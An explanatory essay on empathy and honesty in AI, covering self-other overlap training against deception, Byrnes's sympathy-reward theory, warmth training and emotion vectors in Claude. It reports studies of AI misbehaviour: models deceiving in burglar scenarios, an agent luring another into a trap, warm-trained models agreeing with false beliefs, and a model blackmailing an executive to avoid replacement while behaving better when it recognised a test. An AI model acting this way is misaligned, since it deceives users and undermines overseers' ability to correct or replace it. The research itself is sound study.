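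Small changes to the story made little difference to the two larger models. When the researchers renamed Bob "Oliver", replaced "steal" with "want" or reworded the question, the average deception rate was about 10% for Gemma and under 1% for CalmeRys. Mistral's average was 12%, but its rate was 37% when both the name and the goal changed.

Two new stories were a harder test. In "Treasure Hunt", Bob asks for a hint about where the treasure is. Gemma and CalmeRys went from deceiving him almost every time to never deceiving him, but Mistral still deceived him in 99.7% of cases. In "Escape Room", where the hidden object is a key, Mistral's rate fell only from 98.8% to 59.2%, while the larger models' rates fell to 6.6% and 0.5%. Mistral apparently learned something about burglars and rooms that didn't carry over to a treasure hunt, while the larger models learned something broader. Three models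 are too few to show that size was the reason.

All of these results come from the team that invented the method. The most useful independent test would compare the method with two alternatives: training the same models directly on honest answers, and training them to represent pairs of prompts alike when the pairs have nothing to do with self and other. If either worked as well, the overlap between self and other would not be what makes the method work.

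### Did overlap make the models honest?

If greater overlap made the models more honest, overlap should have risen wherever deception fell. To check, the researchers measured the difference between "you" and "Bob" activations across the models' MLP layers, which process each word's representation separately. The difference fell by 27% in Mistral and 47% in CalmeRys.

In Gemma, the first measure was 0.527 both before and after training, yet deception fell by more than 90 percentage points. The researchers then examined Gemma's attention layers, where the difference had fallen from 11 to 7.67. This is weaker support, because they chose the second measure after finding that the first hadn't changed, and because the training had worked directly on the output of an attention layer. Some overlap probably did increase in Gemma, but this result doesn't establish whether that increase changed its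 answers.

The training did little damage to the models' general ability. On MT-Bench, which grades conversations out of 10, Mistral's score went from 7.26 to 7.3, Gemma's from 8.81 to 8.4 and CalmeRys's from 8.96 to 8.5. The losses in the two larger models are small but would matter to a company that competes on such scores.

### Honesty is not concern

Bob is a burglar, and a truthful answer helps him steal. A model that cared about the owner of the espresso machine would refuse to help either thief. The test therefore measures honesty, and a person can be honest without caring about anyone. For example, a clerk who reads out a customer's overdue balance in front of a full shop is honest but inconsiderate.

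The scenario also involves no real sacrifice, because the wish for the espresso machine is only part of a role the prompt assigns to the model. And the test never varies how Bob will fare, so it can't show whether his welfare affects the answer.

The trained models' explanations don't mention Bob's interests either. After training, Mistral named the right room in one example and added, "The plastic fork in the bedroom is a decoy to mislead others." In another, it wrote that the expensive computer was likely to be in the room where people used it most, although the prompt had already given the computer's location. A model's explanation doesn't reliably show how it reached an answer, but these read more like confusion than honesty.

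Overlap could produce the right answer simply because the model confuses another person with itself. If you want the espresso machine and have to suggest a room to *yourself*, you name the room it is in. A model that processes "suggest a room to Bob" in the same way will name that room to Bob, whether or not it values honesty or Bob.

In every story the researchers used to measure deception, the model and Bob want the same object, so an honest model and one that confuses Bob's wishes with its own would give the same answer. An experimenter could tell them apart by having Bob want a different object. Suppose the model wants the espresso machine, and Bob wants the plastic fork and asks where it is. An honest model would send him to the fork. A confused model would send him to the espresso machine, as would one that had only learned to name the room with the valuable item. Lying wouldn't help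 a model get what it wants in this story, so if models without overlap training did well and those with it did badly, the training would have made the models worse at helping.

### The sandwich problem

The same worry appears in online discussions of the method. One supporter pointed out that if you ask an AI to make you a sandwich, you don't want it to make itself one. The supporter thought this problem would arise only if developers pushed the method too far, but a critic replied that it is serious enough to make the whole proposal unworkable.

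An agent needs to distinguish itself from others in order to help them, even if it gives their welfare the same weight as its own. Suppose a sandwich is worth 5 units to a hungry person and nothing to a machine. If the machine makes this distinction and gives the person's welfare any positive weight *w*, serving the person is worth 5*w* and serving itself is worth 0, so it serves the person. Now suppose that representing itself and the person alike leads the machine to value having the sandwich as if it were hungry too. With *w* = 1, both choices are worth 5, and the machine has no reason to prefer either.

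The overlap could also transfer more dangerous wishes than hunger. In the discussion of his earlier talk, Carauleanu hoped that an AI driven to preserve itself would, through overlap, become driven to preserve people too. But people's wish to stay alive might also transfer to the system and strengthen its resistance to being switched off.

Carauleanu and colleagues address the general concern that their training might erase useful distinctions, though they don't discuss the sandwich. To limit the damage, they adjusted each language model at a single layer and used prompts about one kind of situation. They expect later versions of the training to penalize any decline in ability with a second term in the loss. They also tested whether the trained models could still tell themselves apart from Bob.

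In the "Perspectives" test, the model and Bob are on a game show. The model finds an object in one room, and Bob finds the same kind of object in another and mentions it. The host asks where Bob thinks the object is. A model that no longer distinguished itself from Bob might name the room where it found its own object. Mistral and Gemma answered correctly every time before and after training, while CalmeRys's accuracy fell from 100% to 95.2%.

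This rules out a complete merger. However, the prompt nearly states the answer, and the question is about what Bob believes, while the sandwich problem is about who wants the sandwich or who should get it. A model could keep track of Bob's beliefs and still confuse his wishes with its own.

### An agent that behaves as if it were alone

The team also tried the method on a simulated agent that learns from reward. Two agents, blue and red, move around a space with two landmarks, a goal and a trap. Only blue knows which is which, and red tends to follow blue.

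The researchers first rewarded the blue agent for luring red into the trap. Blue learned to head for the trap while red followed, then go on to the goal. They trained a second blue agent without that reward, and it went straight to the goal. They then gave the deceptive agent 10,000 rounds of overlap training while still rewarding it for deception. Afterward, its movements were much closer to those of the second, honest agent than to its own earlier ones.

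In one respect this is a stronger result than the burglar test, since the agent gave up reward it could have earned by deceiving. But "self" and "other" have unusual meanings here. The researchers took the "self" activations from a moment when red was out of blue's view, and the "other" activations from the same moment with red put into view. So the training pushed blue's network to respond in the same way whether or not red was there. A second term in the loss kept blue's movements close to those of the original deceptive agent in the same situation, and that agent had no one to lure when red was out of view.

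An agent can satisfy both terms most easily by behaving as if it were alone. An agent that ignores the red agent won't lure it into a trap, but also won't warn it or wait for it. Drayton's prisoners with high psychopathy scores were also less affected than others by another figure's presence, and that indifference would count as a success by the overlap measure.

The researchers also used average overlap to tell honest agents from deceptive ones, with 94% accuracy over 100 to 500 rounds and 100% accuracy over longer tests. The method works because an honest agent in this simulation has no reason to react to its follower. But a considerate agent that slowed down to let red catch up would also respond differently when red was in view, and the method might well flag it as deceptive.

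### Would the overlap last?

Byrnes thinks this kind of overlap disappears as an agent learns. *Against empathy-by-default* argues against the idea that empathy arises without any special mechanism because "I am happy" and "someone else is happy" have similar representations. He attributes this idea to Beren Millidge and in part to Carauleanu.

Byrnes offers a counterexample from food. Tofu and feta look alike, so a child who loves tofu may expect to love feta until they taste it. After that, the two foods still share many associations, but the child's liking for one no longer affects their liking for the other. In the same way, he argues, my eating and your eating can share a representation in my brain without my wanting you to eat.

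In the discussion of Carauleanu's talk, Byrnes gave a numerical example. An agent expects 10 units of reward when it is about to eat a cookie. Because its representations of itself and Joe overlap, it also expects 2 units when Joe is about to eat one. Joe eats his cookie and the agent gets nothing, so the learning process lowers that prediction. If each correction removes half the error, the agent expects 1 unit the next time, then 0.5, and after five cookies it expects about 0.06 and has practically stopped caring whether Joe gets one.

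Carauleanu accepted that the agent has an incentive to unlearn the overlap, but pointed out that people don't seem to unlearn it completely. He suggested that they may tolerate small errors of prediction when little is at stake, though he was unsure of this and had no worked-out model. Byrnes replied that the brain probably has special mechanisms to protect its concern for others, and that researchers should find them. Carauleanu agreed, so their disagreement was smaller than it first looked. (Byrnes has since proposed a mechanism of his own that developers might copy.)

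Byrnes's argument suggests that later training could remove the overlap. It doesn't refute the language-model results, since the researchers imposed the overlap directly and then stopped training. But if a company used the method and then rewarded its model for winning negotiations, the model might again treat "me" and "Bob" very differently. The experiment with the blue agent didn't test this, because the overlap loss stayed on for all 10,000 rounds. An obvious next step is to switch the loss off, keep rewarding deception, and count how many rounds pass before blue starts luring red again.

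Even lasting overlap might not make an agent help. Byrnes imagined an AI that suffers when it sees people suffer, and so painlessly kills everyone, learns to pay attention to other things, or prefers the company of happy cartoon characters. These are extreme versions of what Batson's low-empathy students did when they left Elaine to her shocks. Carauleanu replied that he had never thought overlap was enough, and that developers would also have to make sure the agent's other incentives didn't override it.

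### Mirror-neuron patterns in small networks

Carauleanu's team trained for overlap directly, but it may also develop without a loss function that targets it. Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, a master's dissertation from the University of Bath, looked for it in small networks that learned to play "Frog and Toad", a game that rewards cooperation and represents distress as losing energy. Wyrick compared the networks' activations when one character was in distress with their activations when the other was, and created an index of how strongly and consistently the same artificial neurons responded to both.

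Such neurons appeared under certain conditions. The network had to be of a suitable size, so that it had to reuse what it had learned and might use one neuron for both "I am in distress" and "the other is in distress". A network with too much capacity can memorise each situation separately. Wyrick also found that the characters' fates had to be linked. The dissertation calls one group of neurons an "empathy-influenced help circuit" and suggests that similar patterns could give future AI an internal motive for ethical behaviour.

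The finding that networks share neurons between similar situations is plausible, and Byrnes would expect it too, since he accepts that representations of self and other overlap in people. The name "mirror neuron" implies empathy, but the overlap doesn't support that claim. A neuron that responds to anyone's distress may only represent that someone is in distress, which would be just as useful to a network trained to rob the weakest character. Wyrick's networks were trained by supervised learning to copy the moves in their training examples, so any help they gave may only reflect what those examples contained.

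## Language models that sound empathic

Carauleanu's team trained language models to represent themselves and others in similar ways. Companies that sell chatbots pay more attention to how their models sound. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) notes that OpenAI trains its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", and that the companion services Replika and Character.ai design theirs for friendship and romance.

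Language models can infer a lot about what a user feels, and readers often rate their comforting messages above those written by trained people. Neither ability shows that the model cares about the user's welfare. Training a model to sound warmer can also make its answers worse for the user.

### Recognising how someone feels

Psychologists' tests of mind reading are a poor guide to what a language model understands. The story about Sally's marble dates from 1985, and many books and articles repeat it with its answer, so a model may have learned the answer from its training text without following what Sally knows. An experimenter could check by changing the story so that Anne phones Sally to tell her the marble is now in the box. A model that still answers "in the basket" is repeating the familiar story. Scores on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test depend partly on vocabulary, which gives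 a language model an advantage over most people.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked inside a model instead. They work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and they studied Claude Sonnet 4.5:

- They listed 171 words for emotions and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character feels that emotion.
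- They averaged the model's activations over the stories about fear, for example, and subtracted the average for all the emotions. The result is a list of numbers that they call an emotion vector.
- They compared this vector with the model's activations while it read new text, to see how strongly it was representing fear at each point.

They then changed one detail in a message. In one example, a user writes that they feel great, have just taken some Tylenol (a painkiller) and want help getting more. The dose is either 1,000 mg, which is safe, or 8,000 mg, which can kill. The "terrified" vector was more active at the higher dose, especially just before the model's reply.

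The user is equally cheerful in both versions, so the model can't have been responding only to the user's mood or to alarming words. It combined the number with what it had learned about the drug. Batson's unconscious accident victim is a similar case.

The model could also track the emotions of several people. When a text described two people with different emotions and later mentioned the first person again, the vector for that person's emotion became active, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low.

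This is good evidence of cognitive empathy in one model, and memorised answers are a less likely explanation for it than for a high score on a published test. It doesn't show what the model will do with the information.

### Comfort from a machine

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 participants. They read short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one reply from a person and one from GPT-4. They rated how compassionate each reply was, from 1 to 5, and chose the better one.

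In the first two studies, five members of the public wrote the human replies. The researchers had chosen them from a group of ten for how compassionately they wrote. In the other two studies, five volunteers at a Toronto crisis line wrote the human replies.

| Study | Participants | Human writers | AI's average | Humans' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | Selected public | 4.08 | 3.50 |
| 2 | 197 | Selected public | 4.06 | 3.60 |
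| 3 | 247 | Crisis volunteers | 4.08 | 3.47 |
| 4 | 58 | Crisis volunteers | 3.91 | 3.41 |

The difference in the first study was 0.73 standard deviations, which is fairly large for psychology. AI had a bigger lead for bad experiences. In the fourth study, participants also rated how understanding, validating and caring the replies were, and the widest gap was in caring (3.24 against 2.69, or 1.02 standard deviations).

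Telling participants who wrote each reply reduced AI's lead but didn't remove it. In the third study, the lead was 0.83 points among participants who weren't told and 0.38 among those who were. The first group preferred the AI reply 74% of the time, and the second group 62%.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the crisis volunteers. They train for telephone calls, where they can ask questions and use their tone of voice, but here each wrote a single reply to a stranger's paragraph. The participants were also judging comfort meant for someone else. Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the recipients themselves. AI replies made them feel more heard than human replies did, but believing that a reply came from AI made them feel less heard. When replies were labelled accurately, the two effects cancelled out.

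Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy*, isolated the effect of believing that a person wrote a reply. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, people described an emotional situation of their own and received a reply. AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written theirs. Those participants found the reply more empathic and supportive, and it left them with more positive feelings and fewer negative ones. The benefit shrank if they suspected that the supposed human had used AI.

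The label mattered most for replies that emphasised shared feeling and care. This makes sense if people accept that a machine can understand their situation but doubt that it feels anything about it. According to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*, some participants would wait days or weeks for a person's reply rather than get a chatbot's immediately.

People don't always choose the source of empathy they rate more highly. *The AI empathy paradox*, an article on Inzlicht's website, describes four studies by Joshua Wenger's team in which participants could choose between an empathetic response from a person and one from ChatGPT. They chose the person 57–62% of the time, yet rated ChatGPT's responses as more empathetic and better at making them feel heard. Ong and colleagues (2026) find the same conflict across the recent literature in *AI-Generated Empathy*.

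### Inzlicht and Perry on what comfort is worth

Some psychologists think the quality of the comfort language models give is reason enough to welcome it. In *In praise of empathic AI*, Inzlicht, Cameron, D'Cruz and Bloom (2024) gave ChatGPT prompts based on classic empathy experiments. People tend to avoid empathising with strangers and grow reluctant as they tire, but ChatGPT's expressions of empathy showed neither tendency. Desmond Ong similarly says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* that he can text an AI at two in the morning and it will respond for as long as he needs.

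Paul Bloom, who wrote *Against Empathy*, also co-wrote a paper in praise of empathic AI. The two positions seem compatible, because he objects to sharing other people's pain, and a chatbot that offers comfort presumably doesn't do that.

Anat Perry, who worked on Rubin's studies, objects that AI will never know how it feels to be human. She thinks comfort matters partly because of who it comes from. She warns in Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* that if people start to assume AI wrote every message, messages may stop seeming sincere and people may lose the emotional connection.

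Rubin's results support Perry's view of what people value, since identical words did more good when readers thought a person had written them. But they don't show that AI comfort is useless, and someone with nobody to call at two in the morning can't turn to a friend instead.

Perry's objection also bears on whether kind words are evidence of concern. A friend who stays up to write a long reply gives up sleep, so the reply is some evidence of how much the friend cares. A chatbot's patience is useful, but it involves no comparable sacrifice.

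### Training models to be warm

Comforting people also has to be compatible with telling them the truth. Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether training five language models of different sizes for warmth made them less accurate: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o.

The researchers started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies from the model. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite each reply to sound warmer without changing the facts, then fine-tuned the five models on the rewritten replies. They confirmed that this had worked using a measure of whether a text sounds more like something a friend or a stranger would say. Human raters also found the new replies warmer.

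The original and warm versions then answered questions in four categories, and the warm versions made more mistakes in all of them. Their error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge.

The researchers also changed some questions by adding a sentence in which the user expressed a feeling or gave a wrong answer as their own belief. The table shows how many more mistakes the warm models made than the originals.

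| What the user's message contained | Extra errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's summary gives the increase in errors as 10 to 30 percentage points, but the average on plain questions was 7.4 points. That is still a large increase, because the original models were wrong only 4–35% of the time, depending on the task. On average, errors rose by about 60% in relative terms.

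In the paper's illustration, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model expresses sympathy and adds, "You're right, the Earth is flat!" Agreeing with users when they are wrong is called sycophancy, and the warm models were about 40% more likely to do it.

Several checks suggest that warmth caused the extra errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from a drop in Llama-8b's knowledge score, and they refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the extra errors from 7.4 points to 7.0.

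The best check was to train three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style that was direct, brief and emotionally neutral. If fine-tuning itself caused the extra errors, the cold models should have made more errors too. Their error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, also tended to increase errors, but less consistently.

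It is less clear which part of warmth makes models less reliable. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025, preprint) instructed GPT-4o to rewrite replies so that they reassured and encouraged users and validated their feelings. A model that learns to validate feelings may start validating beliefs as well. Cold replies contain less of everything, including reassurance, so comparing them with warm ones can't separate the effect of a friendly tone from that of a habit of agreeing.

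Ibrahim and colleagues define warmth as the degree to which a model's output leads users to infer good intentions. They therefore trained the models to *seem* well-meaning, and nothing in the training rewarded a model for leaving anyone better off. A person who cared about a sad user would be especially careful to give them correct medical information, but in these experiments the user's distress made the models less accurate.

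Companies may do better than this, because the five models date from 2024 and commercial training is more elaborate than a single round of fine-tuning. The researchers suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm disagreement from skilled therapists. But OpenAI has already made a similar mistake with an update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew in April 2025 because the update had made the model sycophantic.

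### Emotion concepts inside Claude

Warmth training changes what a model writes, but a model may also have internal states that affect its behaviour roughly as emotions affect people's. Sofroniew's team tested this by steering, which means adding or subtracting an emotion vector in the model's activations while it runs.

They first asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities, such as being trusted with something important or helping someone defraud elderly people. From its choices they calculated a score for each activity, much as chess players are rated from their games. Being trusted scored 2,465, and helping with the fraud scored 583. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. These are only stated preferences, and the model didn't have to act on them.

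A second experiment measured actions. Claude played Alex, an email assistant at a company that was about to replace it. It learned from the company's emails that Kyle, the executive in charge of the replacement, was having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed Kyle in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector made blackmail more common, and adding "calm" made it much rarer. When the researchers subtracted a large amount of "calm", the model often told the whole company about the affair instead of blackmailing Kyle.

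So these representations both describe emotions in a text and affect the model's behaviour, much as an emotion would affect a person's. Sofroniew and colleagues call them "functional emotions" and stress that the term doesn't imply subjective experience. The model learned from human writing, in which desperate people often take drastic action, and it could use that pattern to generate what Alex does next without feeling desperate.

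The researchers also found no lasting emotional state that belonged to Claude. The vectors mostly reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the words the model is reading or about to write. The same representations encoded the emotions of the user, Claude and invented characters in a dialogue.

The model did represent the current speaker's emotions separately from the other speaker's, using almost unrelated patterns of activation. Claude evidently doesn't need much of the overlap that Carauleanu's team trained for to produce a caring reply, and keeping the two apart should help it distinguish one speaker's wants from the other's.

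In a set of eight prompts, the "loving" vector was more active just before Claude's reply than at the end of the user's message, whether or not the user was in trouble. The increase occurred when a user had lost a job after fifteen years or was ignoring chest pains, but also when a user had to write a boring sales report or had learned that honey never spoils. Because empathic concern depends on perceiving a need, this pattern is closer to a habitual tone of voice than to concern.

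The blackmail experiment also shows how hard it is to meet the condition that nobody is watching. The team had to use an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the finished one recognised the scenario as a test so readily that it never blackmailed anyone. Its good behaviour there is weak evidence of what it would do if it believed the situation was real.

### Are these systems like psychopaths?

In The Conversation's *Empathetic AI has more to do with psychopathy than emotional intelligence*, the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn argues that real empathy requires feeling what it is like to have the other person's emotion. She thinks artificial systems can't do this because they feel nothing, but that they can still recognise emotions, imitate empathy and use both to manipulate people, as psychopaths are thought to do.

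Raffaele Ciriello of the University of Sydney makes a similar comparison in the Cosmos article *Emotional AI psychopaths and digisexuality*. He criticises Replika, which claims more than 10 million users, for encouraging users to believe that its chatbot is conscious and empathetic.

Nerantzi (2025) examines the analogy most carefully, in *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?*. She quotes Jack Henry Abbott, a convicted criminal diagnosed with psychopathy, who wrote that he knew many emotions "only through words, reading, and in my immature imagination". A language model's knowledge of emotions also comes from words. Nerantzi argues that psychopaths and AI agents both lack moral emotions such as guilt and compassion but can still pursue goals rationally. She means strategic, controlled psychopaths who stay out of prison, so much of the research on violent offenders concerns a different group.

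She also points out where the analogy fails. People with psychopathy are conscious and could in principle feel guilt, whereas there is no good evidence that AI systems can feel anything. Misselhorn adds that designers choose a machine's purposes, whereas psychopaths choose their own. If a companion app flatters a lonely user into paying for a subscription, the motive is the company's, and calling the software psychopathic would distract from that.

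The behaviour differs as well. The evidence on psychopathy suggests a weak spontaneous response to other people that an instruction can strengthen, whereas Claude's warm tone appears without any instruction. The sycophantic models in Ibrahim's study failed people by agreeing with them, as a friend who can't bear to disappoint anyone might, and not by exploiting them for gain.

The comparison is still a useful warning against taking fluent expressions of sympathy as evidence of concern. It helps less in predicting what a model will do, because a system that feels nothing could have almost any effect on people, depending on its training.

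Misselhorn has another objection, which would hold even if chatbots behaved perfectly. If a care home gives a lonely resident a machine to talk to, it treats the resident as someone who doesn't need a real listener. She thinks this is treating a person as an object, which is also how Baron-Cohen describes cruelty. She is criticizing the people who run the home, and her objection is strongest when the machine replaces a visitor who would otherwise have come.

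### Caring conduct without feeling

A developer could reply to Misselhorn that a model doesn't have to feel compassion to act as a compassionate person would. Training can reward that behavior directly.

In one of Sofroniew's examples of what this might look like, a user asked Claude for ways to keep young, low-income players spending money on a mobile game with elements of chance. In its reasoning, Claude listed the harm this could do to people who couldn't afford to lose, and it refused. The "anger" vector was active throughout. Neither politeness nor obedience explains the refusal, because the players weren't part of the conversation and the user wanted something bad for them. However, the user was an automated program that tests Claude's behaviour, and Claude gave up nothing obvious by refusing.

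Nerantzi notes that moral emotions help motivate good behaviour in people. They may do so in situations that no rule covers. A model without these emotions has to rely on whatever it learned in training, so the strength of the developer's reply depends on what that training rewards.

Suppose a user wants to hear that another dose of a painkiller is safe, when it isn't. If the model agrees, it gets an average rating of 9 out of 10 but lowers the user's welfare by 5. If it warns the user, it gets a 6 and does no harm. A model that maximises its rating plus *w* times the user's welfare scores 9 − 5*w* for agreeing and 6 for warning, so it gives the warning only when *w* is above 0.6. If developers train it on ratings alone, *w* is 0, and it will endorse the overdose in a sympathetic tone.

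This calculation doesn't involve feeling, so the developer is right that caring conduct is possible without it. But compassion ratings like those in Ovsyannikova's study can't distinguish a model with a *w* of 0 from one with a *w* of 1, because both could write equally comforting prose about anything that doesn't require disagreement.

A better version of the delivery schedule test with the injured driver would make helping interfere with the model's own task. Developers could give a model a long task and a fixed limit on how much text it may read and write, so that anything it does for someone else leaves less for the task. One of the files would mention that a colleague has had bad news and can't finish some work due that night. The developers would then measure how much of the limit the model uses on the colleague, and whether it still helps when what remains is barely enough for its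 own task.

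## Byrnes's proposal to copy the human sympathy drive

Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, doubts that the overlap Carauleanu's team trained for would last. Since 2019, he has been trying to explain why people's concern for each other lasts. He wants to find out how the brain makes other people's welfare rewarding and then build a comparable drive into an AI.

Byrnes's proposal is meant for a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), not for chatbots. This system could learn to do nearly anything a person can, and it would learn by reinforcement, much as he thinks the brain does. Its programmers would have to write its reward function, which Byrnes considers their best opportunity to influence its goals. Nobody has built such a system, and the theory of the brain he relies on is partly guesswork.

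### A part that learns and a part that steers

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, the striatum, the amygdala and the cerebellum. It starts untrained, like a neural network with random settings, and acquires everything a person comes to know. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem. Genes determine its circuits, which supply innate rewards, such as treating pain as bad and eating when hungry as good.

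Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* endorses this picture. In its account, a learning machine can learn almost anything, and the steering subsystem determines what it has to learn. Like Byrnes, the article argues that researchers who want AI to pursue the right goals should study how one part of the brain trains the other.

The division creates a puzzle about social feelings. Suppose Jun tells you that Xiu finds you attractive, and you are delighted. If Jun had named Fang instead, you might have felt nothing, although the two sentences sound almost the same. Your steering subsystem has to produce the delight, but its circuits evolved long before Xiu was born and contain no concept of her. Your cortex has that concept, but only as one unlabelled pattern of activity among millions, and the steering subsystem can't determine from the pattern alone that it stands for Xiu. Byrnes calls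 this the symbol grounding problem.

Hunger is easier, because the body signals it directly. No nerve connects you to a friend's toothache.

An engineer would face the same problem. Yoshida and Man avoided it by specifying in their program which numbers described the partner. But if an AI forms its own concepts, its programmer would have to write "reward this when people are well" before the AI had any concept of people, and without knowing where in the network that concept would appear.

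### From a face to a reward

Byrnes's solution begins with crude detectors in the brainstem that respond to faces, voices, touch and the way people walk. They make mistakes, just as an innate spider detector might respond to a centipede. When a detector fires, it switches on a signal that Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of the same species).

The flag also has to come on when the other person is absent. Byrnes attributes this to small learning circuits he calls short-term predictors. They receive activity from the cortex and learn to predict the steering subsystem's reactions. After you have seen a few spiders, a predictor can make you jump when someone says there is one behind you. In the same way, another predictor learns to switch on the flag when you think about a friend.

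Another predictor trains on your own feelings. When you are in pain, it learns to associate the concept of pain active in your cortex with the real pain registered by the steering subsystem. The steering subsystem already has this information about you, but Byrnes proposes that the predictor can also inform it about other people, because the flag briefly cuts off attention to your own body. For a fraction of a second, the feeling-related concepts in your cortex match your other thoughts, which are about the person you have just noticed. If she looks stressed, the concept of stress becomes active and the predictor signals stress to the steering subsystem, while the flag marks the feeling as someone else's.

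The predictor must not learn during that moment. If it did, it would learn that the concept of pain often occurs without any pain, and the echo would fade, like the agent's interest in Joe's cookies. Byrnes therefore proposes that the predictor learns only while you pay attention to your own body.

Yoshida and Man's decoder works similarly, since it learned from the Possessor's own energy level and then estimated the Partner's. Byrnes's echo may be much less than empathy in the everyday sense. He says it could be just a learned association between a person and a feeling, with no attempt to take that person's perspective. The echo also covers only feelings. If you imagine that the person is looking at a saxophone, the steering subsystem can't use that thought, because it has no concept of saxophones.

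Two more signals turn the echo into a reward. One represents how far you regard the person as a friend or an enemy. The other is a brief jump in arousal when you notice someone, which reflects how much seems to be at stake. You may like your neighbour and your boss equally but react more strongly to your boss's mood. Byrnes presents all this in circuit diagrams, which a simple formula can approximate:

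*reward = importance × friendliness × how pleased the other person seems*

Friendliness is positive for friends and negative for enemies. Importance times friendliness works like the other-regarding weight *w*, except that it changes from one encounter to the next and can be negative.

### A friend breaks her wrist

If a friend falls off her bicycle in front of you and cries out, her voice and face trigger the detectors, the flag comes on, and your attention shifts away from your own body for an instant. The concept of pain becomes active because it fits what you see. The predictor trained on your own injuries signals displeasure, and the flag marks the displeasure as hers.

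With invented numbers, if importance is 2, friendliness is 1 and she seems to be at −3, your reward is −6. You call an ambulance. Once a paramedic has splinted her wrist, she seems to be at −0.5, and your reward rises to −1. Byrnes describes this change as relief, like the lifting of a burden. Your learning subsystem credits whatever you were thinking and doing just before, so calling for help and the thought of her being well both start to seem good. A message that evening about her pain can also upset you, through the predictors.

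If she were an enemy, with friendliness at −1, her fall would give you a reward of 6 and the paramedic would make you feel worse. The same circuit would then produce schadenfreude, pleasure at another person's misfortune.

### Sympathy and approval

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes divides the circuit's output into four kinds of reward, based on whether you regard the other person as a friend and whether that person is thinking about you.

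| | They aren't thinking about you | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy reward: you want them to be happy | Approval reward: you want them to think well of you |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation reward: you want to pick a fight |

Byrnes thinks one circuit can produce both sympathy and a desire for approval because the detectors respond most strongly when someone makes eye contact, turns to face you or says "hey". At those moments the other person is nearly always thinking about you, so if they look pleased, they are probably pleased with *you*, and you learn to seek that. Byrnes also thinks approval explains why people who relieve someone's suffering often end up feeling better than they did before they noticed it.

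Approval reward doesn't require a real audience, since people can feel proud or ashamed when they imagine how Jesus or a cartoon character would judge them. It could therefore make someone behave well in private, but they would want to be a person others would admire, and would care about the other person's welfare only as far as admiration depends on it. Sympathy reward responds to the other person's apparent welfare whether or not anyone is watching, so it is the better candidate for an agent that has to help unobserved.

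Byrnes uses the approval and sympathy rewards to explain differences between people. He suggests that autistic people's arousal is easily triggered, so they respond to a stranger's voice in the distance but find eye contact overwhelming and avoid it. As a result, they would get plenty of practice at sympathy but little at seeking approval. This would fit the evidence that autistic people generally care about others, but Byrnes offers it only as an attempted explanation. In the discussion of *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), he attributes sociopathy mainly to weakness in both rewards.

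### How sympathy produces indifference

The name "sympathy reward" is partly misleading, as Byrnes acknowledges, because the reward gives people a reason to ignore suffering as well as a reason to reduce it. If you had cycled away from your injured friend and thought about something else, your reward would have gone from −6 to 0, a bigger improvement than you got by calling the ambulance. Batson's low-empathy students made a similar choice when they could leave Elaine.

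Byrnes lists five ways in which sympathy can fail to respond to someone who is suffering:

- You don't think about the person at all.
- You think about them without seeing them as a person, for example by concentrating on a deformity or regarding them as an automaton.
- You see them as an enemy.
- You see them as unimportant.
- You believe they are doing fine when they aren't.

Any of these can happen by accident, but each also brings relief, so people have a motive to talk themselves into it. A factory owner who finds it painful to think about his workers' injuries might avoid the factory floor, decide that the workers are troublemakers, or tell himself that they are used to it.

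This reverses part of Baron-Cohen's account of cruelty. In Byrnes's theory, a *working* sympathy drive can lead people to switch off their empathy, because someone who felt nothing for the workers would have no need to dehumanize them. Strengthening the drive might therefore make some people kinder but make others try harder to suppress their empathy.

Byrnes thinks the real puzzle is why anyone ever pays attention to a suffering friend. He suggests that people do so partly because they enjoy thinking of themselves as compassionate, which is another effect of approval reward. He also suggests that anxiety forces their attention back to what worries them, and that they have separate drives to love people and spend time with them. An engineer who copied only sympathy reward would leave out most of what stops people from looking away.

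Sympathy can also do harm when it works. It favours whoever seems to be suffering now, which Byrnes considers the main truth in Paul Bloom's *Against Empathy*. He disagrees with Bloom's claim that rational compassion has nothing to do with empathy, because he thinks sympathy reward is a large part of why compassion seems good to anyone. Sympathy also lets a good actor manipulate people by pretending to be miserable, and it gives people some reason to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink. Most people would never do this, which Byrnes attributes to approval reward.

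### Evidence and conjecture

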